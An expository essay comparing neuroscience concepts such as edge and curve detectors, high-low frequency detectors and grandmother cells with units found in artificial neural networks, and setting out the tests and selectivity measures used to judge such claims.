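# How ideas from neuroscience have fared as accounts of what happens inside artificial neural networks

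## What it means to find a brain concept in an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its answers are right. Its inventors took the name and some of the idea from the nervous system. Researchers have repeatedly reported that networks trained for practical jobs contain things neuroscientists first described in brains, including cells that respond to edges, cells that respond to one familiar person, cells that mark an animal's position, and, in 2026, a "global workspace", the limited shared store that one theory of consciousness describes. Most of these reports come from interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internals. Judging the reports requires some vocabulary and a few tests.

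### Units, layers and training

This example uses a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input is a three-by-three grid of pixels showing a thin line through the centre. A dark pixel counts as 1 and a blank one as 0. The basic part of the network is the unit, or artificial neuron, which computes a single number by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the results and, in a common design, replacing a negative total with zero. One unit in this network has weights of 1 down the middle column, −1 at the left and right ends of the middle row, and 0 at the four corners.

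An upright line covers the middle column and gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A diagonal line covers two corners and the centre and gives 1. A level line gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0. These outputs are the unit's activations, and plotting them against the angle of the line gives a tuning curve, which is highest for the upright line and lowest for the level one. Neuroscientists have long drawn such curves for cells in the visual system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) defines a tuning curve as a mapping from the magnitude of some property of the input to the magnitude of the response. The unit is selective for upright lines, meaning it responds more strongly to them than to other lines. How much more strongly it must respond to count as selective depends on the measure, and researchers have used several.

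A layer is a set of units that process the same input in parallel, and its activations are the input to the next layer. A real network learns its weights instead of having them chosen by hand. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs each example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the little network might learn to tell upright lines from level ones, with or without forming a unit like the one above.

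Information can also be spread across several units. If a second unit responds to level lines, then the first activation minus the second is a better guide to the angle than either activation alone. In *Zoom In*, an essay on interpreting image networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the fundamental parts of a network are features, and that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest direction. A practical reason for this wider definition was that one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

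Researchers often use two techniques, decoding and ablation. Decoding means training a simple readout to recover a property of the input, such as the angle of a line, from a layer's activations. Interpretability researchers call this readout a probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that linear probing is essentially the same method as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use on brain scans. Ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, means silencing a unit or a direction to find out what the network can no longer do.

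### Transformers

Language models such as Claude and GPT use a layout called the transformer. Give one the text "The opposite of vertical is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From there on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Attention layers move information between positions, so one of them might copy something about "vertical" to the position of "is". Feed-forward layers, which consist of units much like the one in the nine-pixel network, work on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as a plain sum:

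new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "horizontal" should be among the most probable.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. The paper also pointed out that rotating the stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual numbers in the stream therefore have no special standing. Looking for the equivalent of brain cells among them makes little sense, so researchers look for directions instead.

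### Borrowing from the brain and finding something in a network

Engineers have often copied the brain on purpose. The best-known case is convolution, a design loosely modelled on the visual system, in which a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. If the upright-line unit belonged to such a network, there would be a copy of it at every position. Finding those copies would not be a discovery, because an engineer designed the network to have them. But if training starts with random weights and produces a detector for upright lines, the detector's likeness to cells in the visual cortex is a finding about the network, because no engineer chose those weights.

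A claim to have found a brain concept in a network is a claim about what training produced. It differs from the claim that a network is a good model of the brain, which researchers often test by using the network's activations to predict recordings from neurons. It can be hard to tell whether a concept was found in a network or borrowed from neuroscience in designing it, because a choice of layout or training signal can be largely responsible for a likeness that no one intended.

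### Why interpretability researchers turned to neuroscience

Engineers choose a network's layout, its examples and its training procedure, and these determine the rest. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says his co-founder Chris Olah is fond of remarking that people grow these systems more than they build them. Someone studying a trained network is therefore in roughly the same position as a neuroscientist studying a brain, because both have a working system but no blueprint for it. Zhonghao He and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should adopt the methods neuroscientists have developed over decades and watch for the pitfalls they have learned to recognize.

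Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist records from a limited number of cells, with noise, for a limited time, and even a complete map of the brain's wiring would leave out how strong each connection is. An interpretability researcher can record every unit on millions of inputs, look up every weight, silence any unit, and share the identical network with colleagues. Convolutional networks also repeat the same unit across positions in the image, so researchers need to study it only once. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early visual layers of InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex.

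In 2026, Olah made the argument to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he told them that language models are easier to study than brains and asked for their help. The audience applauded a hostile question. The attendee agreed that the models are easier to study but thought Olah had misjudged the audience, because many people there wanted to understand animals rather than intelligent systems in general.

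Easy access also raises the standard of evidence, because a researcher with the whole network on a disk can run the controls, while someone recording from a few hundred cells in a rat may have to settle for a resemblance.

### Four questions for any such claim

1. Does the thing meet a stated measure of resemblance to its counterpart in the brain?
2. Does it also appear in an untrained network, or in one trained for another purpose?
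3. Does changing it alter the network's behaviour as the brain concept predicts?
4. Did the concept predict anything that a plain engineering account would not?

A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. Some neurons in monkeys respond most strongly to a particular number of items, such as three, and less and less as the count moves away from it. Suppose a team has a network that sorts photographs of shop shelves into "restock" and "full". The team shows it pictures of one to five black dots and looks for the same tuning. They call a unit a "number unit" if its average response to one count is at least twice its average response to any other. Of 1,000 units, 60 meet this criterion, and the team reports that the network contains number neurons.

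Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that work on single units relied too heavily on striking pictures, in which researchers can find whatever they already expect. The rule is useful because units can fail to meet its threshold, but it doesn't explain why 60 units passed.

A second team runs the same analysis on an untrained control, the same network with random weights, and 55 units pass. In a network trained to tell day from night, 58 pass. This happens because more dots means more ink. If you add and subtract responses that begin to rise at different amounts of ink, some of the results will peak in the middle, without any counting or shelves involved.

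This has happened with real methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found "significant" brain responses because their analysis, like many at the time, did not correct for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reproduces the error with BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a probe could tell the two apart with some success. A standard statistical correction would remove the correlations. The paper argues that effects well above chance but no larger than those in a random network are harder to catch, because this requires a comparison with such a network.

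Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a case of that kind in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and scored how well short written explanations matched the features. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. A different measurement did separate them, because features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Other findings clearly distinguish trained networks from random ones. For example, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how many input features each output feature of a layer depends on, and found that the dependence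 was always substantially sparser in trained models.

A brain concept can be real even if it also appears in a random network. As Heap and colleagues note, a random network still performs some computation, such as preserving structure already present in its input. But finding the concept there undercuts any claim that a trained network developed it because its task required it.

The team then silences the 60 units in the shelf-sorting network. Accuracy drops from 94 to 93 per cent at every count, the same drop as when the team silences 60 units at random. If the units worked like number neurons, silencing the ones tuned to three should have harmed only the network's decisions about shelves with three items. A probe could recover the number of dots from those units, but the network's accuracy hardly depended on them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a human parallel in *Mechanistic Interpretability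 Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode what category of object a person is looking at from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

The damage has to be the kind the brain concept predicts, since silencing enough of any network will do some damage. Neuroscientists value the double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. Even so, ablation can make a part seem more or less important than it is. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one song region disrupted singing at once, apparently because the sudden silence upset circuits downstream, although birds with permanent damage there recovered. In language models, later components can partly make up for an ablated one, which hides its contribution.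 The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between the two fields, warns that interventions can tie a function to the wrong part of a network. I would trust a specific pattern of damage more than the amount of damage.

 The pattern is harder to get by accident.

The number-neuron account and the plain account still differ in their predictions. If the units are tuned to number, their tuning should stay the same when the dots change size, because three large dots are still three. If they respond to how much of the picture is dark, larger dots should shift the tuning towards smaller counts. When the team enlarges the dots, the tuning shifts as the plain account predicts.

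This test requires someone to write down the rival account before the experiment, along with the result that would count against each account, much as Leavitt and Morcos recommend. A claim can fail this test even if it does well on all the others. Units might resemble their counterparts in the brain, appear only after training on the right task, and cause exactly the expected failures when silenced, but any engineer who knew the task would have predicted all of this. The brain concept would then accurately name what the network contains, but it would not have helped anyone find it.

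## Edge and curve detectors in image networks, 1959 to 2023

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Spots of light, which strongly activate cells in the eye, had little effect on most of these cells. Hubel later recalled that they found a better stimulus partly by luck, when a cell burst into activity as they pushed a glass slide into their projector. It had reacted to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge. The cell responded strongly to a line at one angle, and its response faded as they turned the line. Other cells responded best to other angles.

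By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had divided cells in the cat's visual cortex into two kinds. A simple cell has separate regions where light raises or lowers its response, so a line must be at the right angle and in the right place to excite it. A complex cell responds to a line at the right angle almost anywhere within its receptive field, the small part of the scene that affects it.

### The Gabor function

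In a simple cell, the shape of those regions determines the angle to which the cell responds, and their width determines how fine a pattern it responds to, as *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings* explains. The usual mathematical model is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell curve. The bell curve makes the stripes fade out towards the border. Sinauer's *Gabor Patches*, a textbook page, notes that a striped pattern with an abrupt border would contain extra edges, which could confuse a neuron in an experiment. In two dimensions the function is

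g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

where u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here x and y give the position relative to the centre, θ is the angle, and u and v measure distance across and along the stripes. The first factor is the bell curve, where σ sets the width and γ sets how far the curve stretches along the stripes. The second factor is the wave, where λ is the width of one full cycle from light to dark and back, and φ, the phase, shifts the stripes sideways. Setting φ to 0 puts a bright bar down the middle with dark on both sides, while setting it to 90 degrees puts light on one side and dark on the other, which matches an edge. The upright-line unit in the nine-pixel network was a crude Gabor filter with φ at 0.

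A common model of the complex cell takes two simple cells whose phases differ by 90 degrees, squares their outputs and adds the results. As a striped pattern moves sideways, one output varies as the cosine of the pattern's position and the other as the sine. The sum of their squares stays constant, so the model cell responds equally wherever the stripes fall.

### The first layer of AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image recognition contest in 2012 with AlexNet, a classifier they trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a set of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. The filters are easy to inspect because anyone can print their weights as small pictures. Many are striped patches at various angles and widths, much like Gabor functions, and others are blobs of colour.

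Convolution guaranteed that the filters would be local, but the stripes and their angles came from training.

Very different learning methods give similar filters. By 2014 these filters were so familiar that Jason Yosinski and colleagues remarked that a researcher who didn't find them would suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. Some of the methods use no labels. Sparse coding, for example, learns a set of patterns so that it can rebuild any image patch from only a few of them.

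These methods have the photographs in common. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a filter that subtracts one area from another responds little where brightness is uniform and more where it changes. Similarity between pairs of pixels isn't enough to explain the result, though. In natural images, that similarity depends mostly on how far apart the pixels are, and a method that uses only this information produces waves that run across the whole patch. Edges add another regularity, because many waves line up at the same place at an edge. Methods that can use this regularity, such as those that favour filters with rare but strong responses, produce short, local stripes.

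### Brains or the statistics of images

If a classifier and a method without labels both produce Gabor filters, we learn little from the filters about how either one resembles a brain. Gabor filters are a good first step in describing natural images, so a visual system shaped by those images might well develop them too. On the four questions, the resemblance is real and depends on training, since random weights look like noise. It doesn't depend on the task, and a simple account based on image statistics predicts it.

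The likeness also doesn't show that the cortex learns its filters as AlexNet did. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1963 that very young kittens with no visual experience already had cells selective for angle. Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022), in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex*, offered an explanation based on wiring. Some inputs to the cortex respond to light coming on and others to light going off, and the two kinds cluster in different places. A model in which each cell adds up a few of the nearby signals accounted for the local variety of receptive fields. Evolution could have favoured that wiring because it suits natural images, in which case both explanations would be true.

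### From edges to curves

Monkeys have cells in V4, an area further along the visual pathway, that respond to curved parts of an object's outline. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet with 362 shapes that neuroscientists had used to study such cells. Many units had curvature tuning close to that of good examples from V4, and the tuning held when the shapes moved. In comments published with the paper, a reviewer found it unsurprising that the tuning held, because convolutional networks tolerate small shifts by design.

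Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, investigated whether units that seem to detect curves really do. Researchers disagreed about whether networks contained meaningful features, and curves made a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, they are easy to draw, and the units sit close enough to the input for someone to trace every connection back to the pixels. The team studied ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 and did most of the manual work on a single unit.

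The team first used a program that started from noise and adjusted the pixels to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the program also rewarded variety. Because such extreme images can mislead, the team then tested the unit on photographs. It was active in only 11 per cent of cases. Many of the photographs that activated it most strongly showed clocks. The unit was responding to their curved rims, which the team found by tracing which inputs from the previous layer had caused the response.

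Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how the unit had responded to them. Almost all the strong responses were to curves in the right orientation. Weak responses were far more common and came from a much wider mix of images. To allow for this, the team weighted each response by its size and frequency, and found that clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's average output. The remaining 45 per cent is a lot for a supposedly pure curve detector. The team blamed noise and labelling mistakes, and did find faint curves in some of the images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. By then he had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages. The case that the unit detects only curves still rests partly on the team's own reading of the images.

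The tuning curves were cleaner. The team rotated photographs and recorded all ten units. Each unit's response peaked once, around its own angle, and as one fell, another rose. Together, the ten units covered the range of orientations, with some gaps.

The team next drew curves, as neuroscientists do, because photographs aren't labelled with the radius of each curve. A simple arc of the right angle and radius could raise a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. To check that the units weren't responding to any shape at the right angle, the team drew corners and gradually rounded them off. Corners produced some response, mainly when one arm lay along the edge of the curve the unit detects, and the response grew as the corner became an arc. The drawings also exposed a weakness in the units,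 whose response could shift by several standard deviations after changes in angle or curvature too small for a person to notice.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

A very well-equipped neuroscientist might do the work described so far. Many different circuits could give a cell the same tuning curve, however thoroughly it is measured, but in InceptionV1 researchers can inspect the circuit itself.

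The weights between two units in a convolutional network form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. This grid is hard to interpret without knowing what the two units respond to. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk to other researchers, Olah describes how earlier curve units excite a later one when their angles match and inhibit it when their angles are opposite. The grids of weights rotate with the angle of the later unit, so an explanation of one unit largely explains the others. The full chain runs from Gabor filters to lines, then to small early curves, and then to the ten later units.

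Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Curve Circuits* by setting the weights themselves. They wrote a short program that filled in the connections for hundreds of units across five layers, following the algorithm they thought they had found, without copying the learned weights. On drawn curves, the hand-made units approximated the originals over a range of angles and radii. They handled colour and texture less well.

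Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that putting the hand-coded units into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. He puts the circuit at roughly 50,000 weights. "Mostly" is hard to interpret without knowing how far accuracy falls when the curve units are silenced. If it falls only a little, almost any replacement would look good. The match on drawn curves is stronger evidence, since random units would not produce it.

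Researchers can rebuild a circuit in an artificial network, which nobody can do with a cell in a cat's cortex. Unlike ablation, a working replacement shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the behaviour, at least on the stimuli tested.

Earlier work on InceptionV1 did not settle whether its ten curve-detecting units were the right things to count. There were gaps in the units' tuning, and the layer also contained units that responded to curves at two quite different angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders and found further curve features, spread across several units, that filled some of the gaps. One of the two-angle units broke down mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover two-angle feature, which shrank as Gorton made the method favour fewer active features. The paper is an early report based on chosen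 examples, but it suggests that the earlier work had found real curve detectors and missed some that were spread across several units.

### High-low frequency detectors

Neuroscientists knew about curve cells before anyone examined InceptionV1, but they knew of none like the fifteen units described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). Each unit responds to fine detail on one side of its patch of the image and a smooth, coarse pattern on the other, such as the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird against a blurred background, or the latticework of a microphone. The units also respond where detail changes within one object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so they don't detect only object boundaries.

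The weights again made the mechanism clear. All fifteen units take input from the same two groups of units in earlier layers, one that responds to fine patterns in general and one that responds to coarse patterns in general. The units differ in how these inputs are arranged. One has fine on the left and coarse on the right, another has the reverse, and the others are arranged at other angles. Of the 20 units in the next layer most strongly connected to these fifteen, eight help to detect boundaries, often regardless of which side has the fine detail. Similar detectors appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all about 30 per cent of the way through the network.

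The 2021 article speculated that natural vision might use the same cue. In March 2023, Ding, Tran and colleagues posted a preprint reporting something close to it in mice. *Nature Neuroscience* published the work in 2026 as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

Their method borrowed from interpretability as well as neuroscience. The preprint's 2025 version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, describes how the team showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of cells in the first visual area of the cortex. They trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses, then used it to generate 20 images per cell. The images were as different from one another as possible, but each was predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the cell's best response. The next day the team tested such images on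 the same cells, and most worked. For one example cell, two of ten images fell significantly short of the 85 per cent mark, or one after correction for multiple tests.

Some cells behaved like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and a small subset behaved like their complex cells. In many others, one part of the receptive field responded to a fine texture even when the texture shifted, while the other part required a particular coarse pattern in a fixed place. The border between the two parts tended to follow the boundaries of objects. In a University of Göttingen announcement, Andreas Tolias, a senior member of the team, contrasts these cells with classic cells, which respond to edges defined by brightness.

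Ding and colleagues report that similar half-fine, half-coarse patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks. These units broadly resemble the mouse cells but differ in the details. In InceptionV1 both halves are generic, because the units' inputs respond to almost any fine or coarse pattern. The mouse cells are more selective, with a fine half that responds to a particular texture and a coarse half that doesn't tolerate shifts at all.

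The evidence about wiring also differs. InceptionV1's weights show how each detector combines its two halves and which later units use the result. The mouse team concluded from anatomical data that cells tend to tolerate more variation than the cells that feed them. This finding describes the general order of processing but does not explain how a mouse cell comes to have two different halves.

The team found the images by searching inside a convolutional network, so the search might have favoured patterns that such networks represent easily. Cells in live mice did respond to the images, which partly addresses this concern, but the test can't reveal equally effective images that the search missed.

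The mouse team set out to map whatever variation each cell would tolerate, and would have searched the same way if no one had ever described a high-low frequency detector. So although these detectors were described in artificial networks first, the mouse study was not testing a prediction from that work.

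## Grandmother cells and highly selective units, 1967 to 2021

Hubel and Wiesel found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific patterns. In 1965 they wrote that the areas they had studied went only a short way towards explaining how people perceive everyday shapes. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski built on this work in a 1967 book, where he speculated that the brain has "gnostic units", single cells that respond to a face, a hand, an emotional expression or a place. Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* that Konorski also drew on studies of patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces, after brain damage, and of monkeys that had trouble telling objects apart by sight after damage to the temporal lobe.

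The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, about a neurosurgeon who works on mother cells before moving on to grandmother cells. The surgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother and removes them from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday but can't say who cooked them.

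In the early 1970s Charles Gross and his colleagues reported cells in the temporal lobes of monkeys that responded selectively to hands and faces. Konorski took them as confirmation of his theory. But even the most selective face cells usually also respond more weakly to several other faces, and Gross concluded that groups of such cells probably identify a face together.

### Three claims under one name

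Nobody has conclusively disproved the idea of grandmother cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats it as an instructive failure, partly because researchers never settled whether such a cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond to a voice or a smell as well as a face.

People who say that a cell is "for" something may mean that it responds mostly to that thing, that it responds to nothing else, or that it is the only cell that represents it, so recognition would fail without it. A smoke alarm that also goes off when someone takes a hot shower responds mostly, but not only, to smoke, and the residents don't depend on it if the house has five others. A modest set of pictures can show that a cell responds mostly to one thing. Ruling out everything else takes a very large set, and finding out whether the brain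 depends on the cell requires removing it.

Theorists describe the wider disagreement as one between localist and distributed codes. In a localist code, each thing has its own unit, while in a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A distributed code is sparse if only a small fraction of the units are active at once. A sparse code can look localist to a researcher who records from only a few cells and tests only a few pictures.

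### The Jennifer Aniston cells

The most famous evidence came from eight people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes deep in their brains to find where the seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues used the same electrodes to record cells while the patients looked at pictures on a laptop, and reported the results in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Later, the team showed several new views of whatever had excited a cell.

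In one patient, a cell in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. It responded very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A third recording, which mixed the signals of several cells, showed responses to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The cells in all three recordings were evidently responding to something other than a shape.

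The team made 993 recordings, some of one cell and others of a few cells that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person, landmark, animal or object. Eight of the 51 also responded to a second individual or object. These results are good evidence that some cells respond mostly to one thing, but they count against the claim that such cells respond to nothing else.

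Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found one cell per person, because they had found responsive cells too easily. If a cell responded to only one of the thousands of people and things a patient knew, a researcher with a hundred pictures would almost never show the right one. Members of the team explained in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that finding one Aniston cell among the few they could record strongly suggested that there were others.

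In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues turned this reasoning into an estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They assumed that every cell responds to the same fraction of the things a person can recognise, and calculated which fractions would make the results of 34 recording sessions likely. Their best estimate with a strict definition of a response was 0.54 per cent. An adult may recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 things, so each cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion cells in the region, some 5 million would respond to each thing. The true fraction could be lower, because the electrodes miss silent cells and the team chose pictures that the patients would know.

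The claim that a single cell alone represents its subject has the least support. Patients who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images, which is why Quian Quiroga and colleagues connected the cells they found there with memory rather than sight. Thomas and French, in *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing*, looked for reports of people who had lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object, and found none. The lack of reports isn't decisive, because the usual definition allows many copies of a grandmother cell, and a stroke is unlikely to destroy every copy and nothing else.

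### Tulips, toast and the case for grandmother cells

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, has long argued that his colleagues reject an absurd version of grandmother cell theory. In the version he defends in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, a cell responds most strongly to one familiar category, such as a known person or word, and more weakly to similar ones. The brain identifies the category when the cell's response passes a threshold, so weak responses to other faces don't count against the theory.

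Failing to find cells for strangers doesn't count against the grandmother cell theory. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that about 200 cells in monkeys jointly encoded human faces, with each cell following a particular dimension of facial appearance. Commentators took this as refuting the theory, but Bowers pointed out that the monkeys didn't know the people. Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019), in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, extended the complaint to the main evidence against the theory. The complaint is fair, but it only removes an objection and doesn't show that any cell identifies a particular person.

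Bowers had made his case at length in 2009. Plaut and McClelland's reply the next year, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, distinguished which cells become active when someone sees a thing from where the brain stores its knowledge of that thing. They used a model of reading that has one unit for each word. Showing it "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", so recordings would show activity spread over several units. Yet the model's knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections of one unit, and without that unit the model would no longer recognize "time" as a word. A localist store can thus produce distributed activity, and recordings alone may not reveal that the store is localist.

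Their main objection concerned what counts as one thing. McClelland's grandmother clearly does, but it is less clear whether a tulip on his dining table does, or the slice of toast Bowers ate on a particular morning. Bowers saw that slice only once, so he must have recognised it from his experience of other slices. A single cell for all toast would ignore differences that sometimes matter, such as the kind of bread. If each past slice had its own cell, recognising a new slice would involve many cells, and the code would be distributed.

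Bowers answered that the theory needs a cell only for what a person can identify. McClelland needs one for a particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and other cells active at the same time can represent the details. This account relies so much on a pattern of activity to explain how a person sees a tulip that the two sides are closer than they sound. They still disagree about whether a single cell determines the identification, which researchers can test for every unit in an artificial network.

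### A face unit and many object detectors

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, cited grandmother cells as their inspiration. They tested whether a network could develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. They trained a network with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was trained to compress and reconstruct each image while keeping few units active.

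The team then tested each unit on 37,000 images, about 35 per cent of them faces, counting any response above a threshold as a face. The best unit was right 81.7 per cent of the time. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8 per cent, and the best of 100,000 simple filters taken from the training images scored 74 per cent. When the team removed images with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best unit scored 72.5 per cent. The unit's selectivity therefore depended on having faces in the training set. The team also found units that responded to cat faces and human bodies.

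The result became famous as the network that discovered cats. It is modest evidence for grandmother cells, because the best unit misjudged nearly one image in five and responded to faces in general, not to a particular person. That unit resembles Gross's monkey cells more than the Aniston cell.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues made broader claims in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. None of the labels were for objects. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the regions responsible and asked online workers to name the common theme and mark any images that didn't fit. They classed a unit as an object detector if the theme was an object and at least three quarters of the images fitted it.

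In a late layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit preferring a different sort of lamp. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguished one scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). The task explains this well, because a network that has to recognise bedrooms benefits from detecting beds. Since six units responded to lamps, it is unlikely that any one of them is the network's only means of recognising lamps.

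### Precision, hit rate and false alarms

A unit's 60 favourite images reveal little about how it responds to the rest. Suppose a test set has 50,000 photographs, 50 of which show butterflies, and 19 of the 20 images that activate a certain unit most are butterflies. Three measures describe how well the unit detects them once someone has set a threshold:

- Precision is the share of images above the threshold that are butterflies.
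- The hit rate is the share of all butterflies that are above the threshold.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of all the other images that are above it.

Setting the threshold just below the top 20 images gives a precision of 95 per cent but misses 31 of the 50 butterflies. Lowering it enough to catch 45 of them also lets through 2,000 other images.

| Threshold | Butterflies above it | Other images above it | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
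|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 1 | 95% | 38% | 0.002% |
| Low | 45 | 2,000 | about 2% | 90% | 4% |

At the low threshold, the unit still separates butterflies from other images fairly well, since it detects nine in ten butterflies and wrongly flags only one in 25 other images. Precision is poor because butterflies are rare in this collection. If half the images were butterflies, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 96 per cent. Scores therefore aren't comparable between test sets with different proportions of the target category, such as Le's faces and this collection.

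Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used another measure, adapted from neuroscience, that needs no threshold:

class selectivity = (m1 − m2) / (m1 + m2)

m1 is the unit's mean response to its preferred class, and m2 is its mean response to all other images. If the butterfly unit averages 8 for butterflies and 0.5 for everything else, its selectivity is 7.5 / 8.5, or 0.88. A selectivity of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the unit responds to only one class.

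Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) used invented cases in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* to show that averages can mislead. A unit that responds to a single butterfly photograph and nothing else scores a perfect 1, even though it misses every other butterfly. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but always slightly more to butterflies, scores only 0.06, even though a well-placed threshold would pick out every butterfly without error.

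The following year Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), a team that included Bowers, applied these measures to thousands of units in AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. One unit looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies. Its class selectivity was 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarchs. But the test images included 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admitted those 60 images had a hit rate of only 5 per cent, and 72 monarchs produced no response. When the team used the threshold that best balanced detecting monarchs against rejecting other images, more than 99 per cent of the images above it were not monarchs. Gale and colleagues call this figure a false-alarm rate, but it is the complement of precision, and it is so high partly because monarchs made up fewer than two in every thousand images.

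Another unit had a class selectivity of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly. No unit in the hidden layers perfectly separated one class from all the others.

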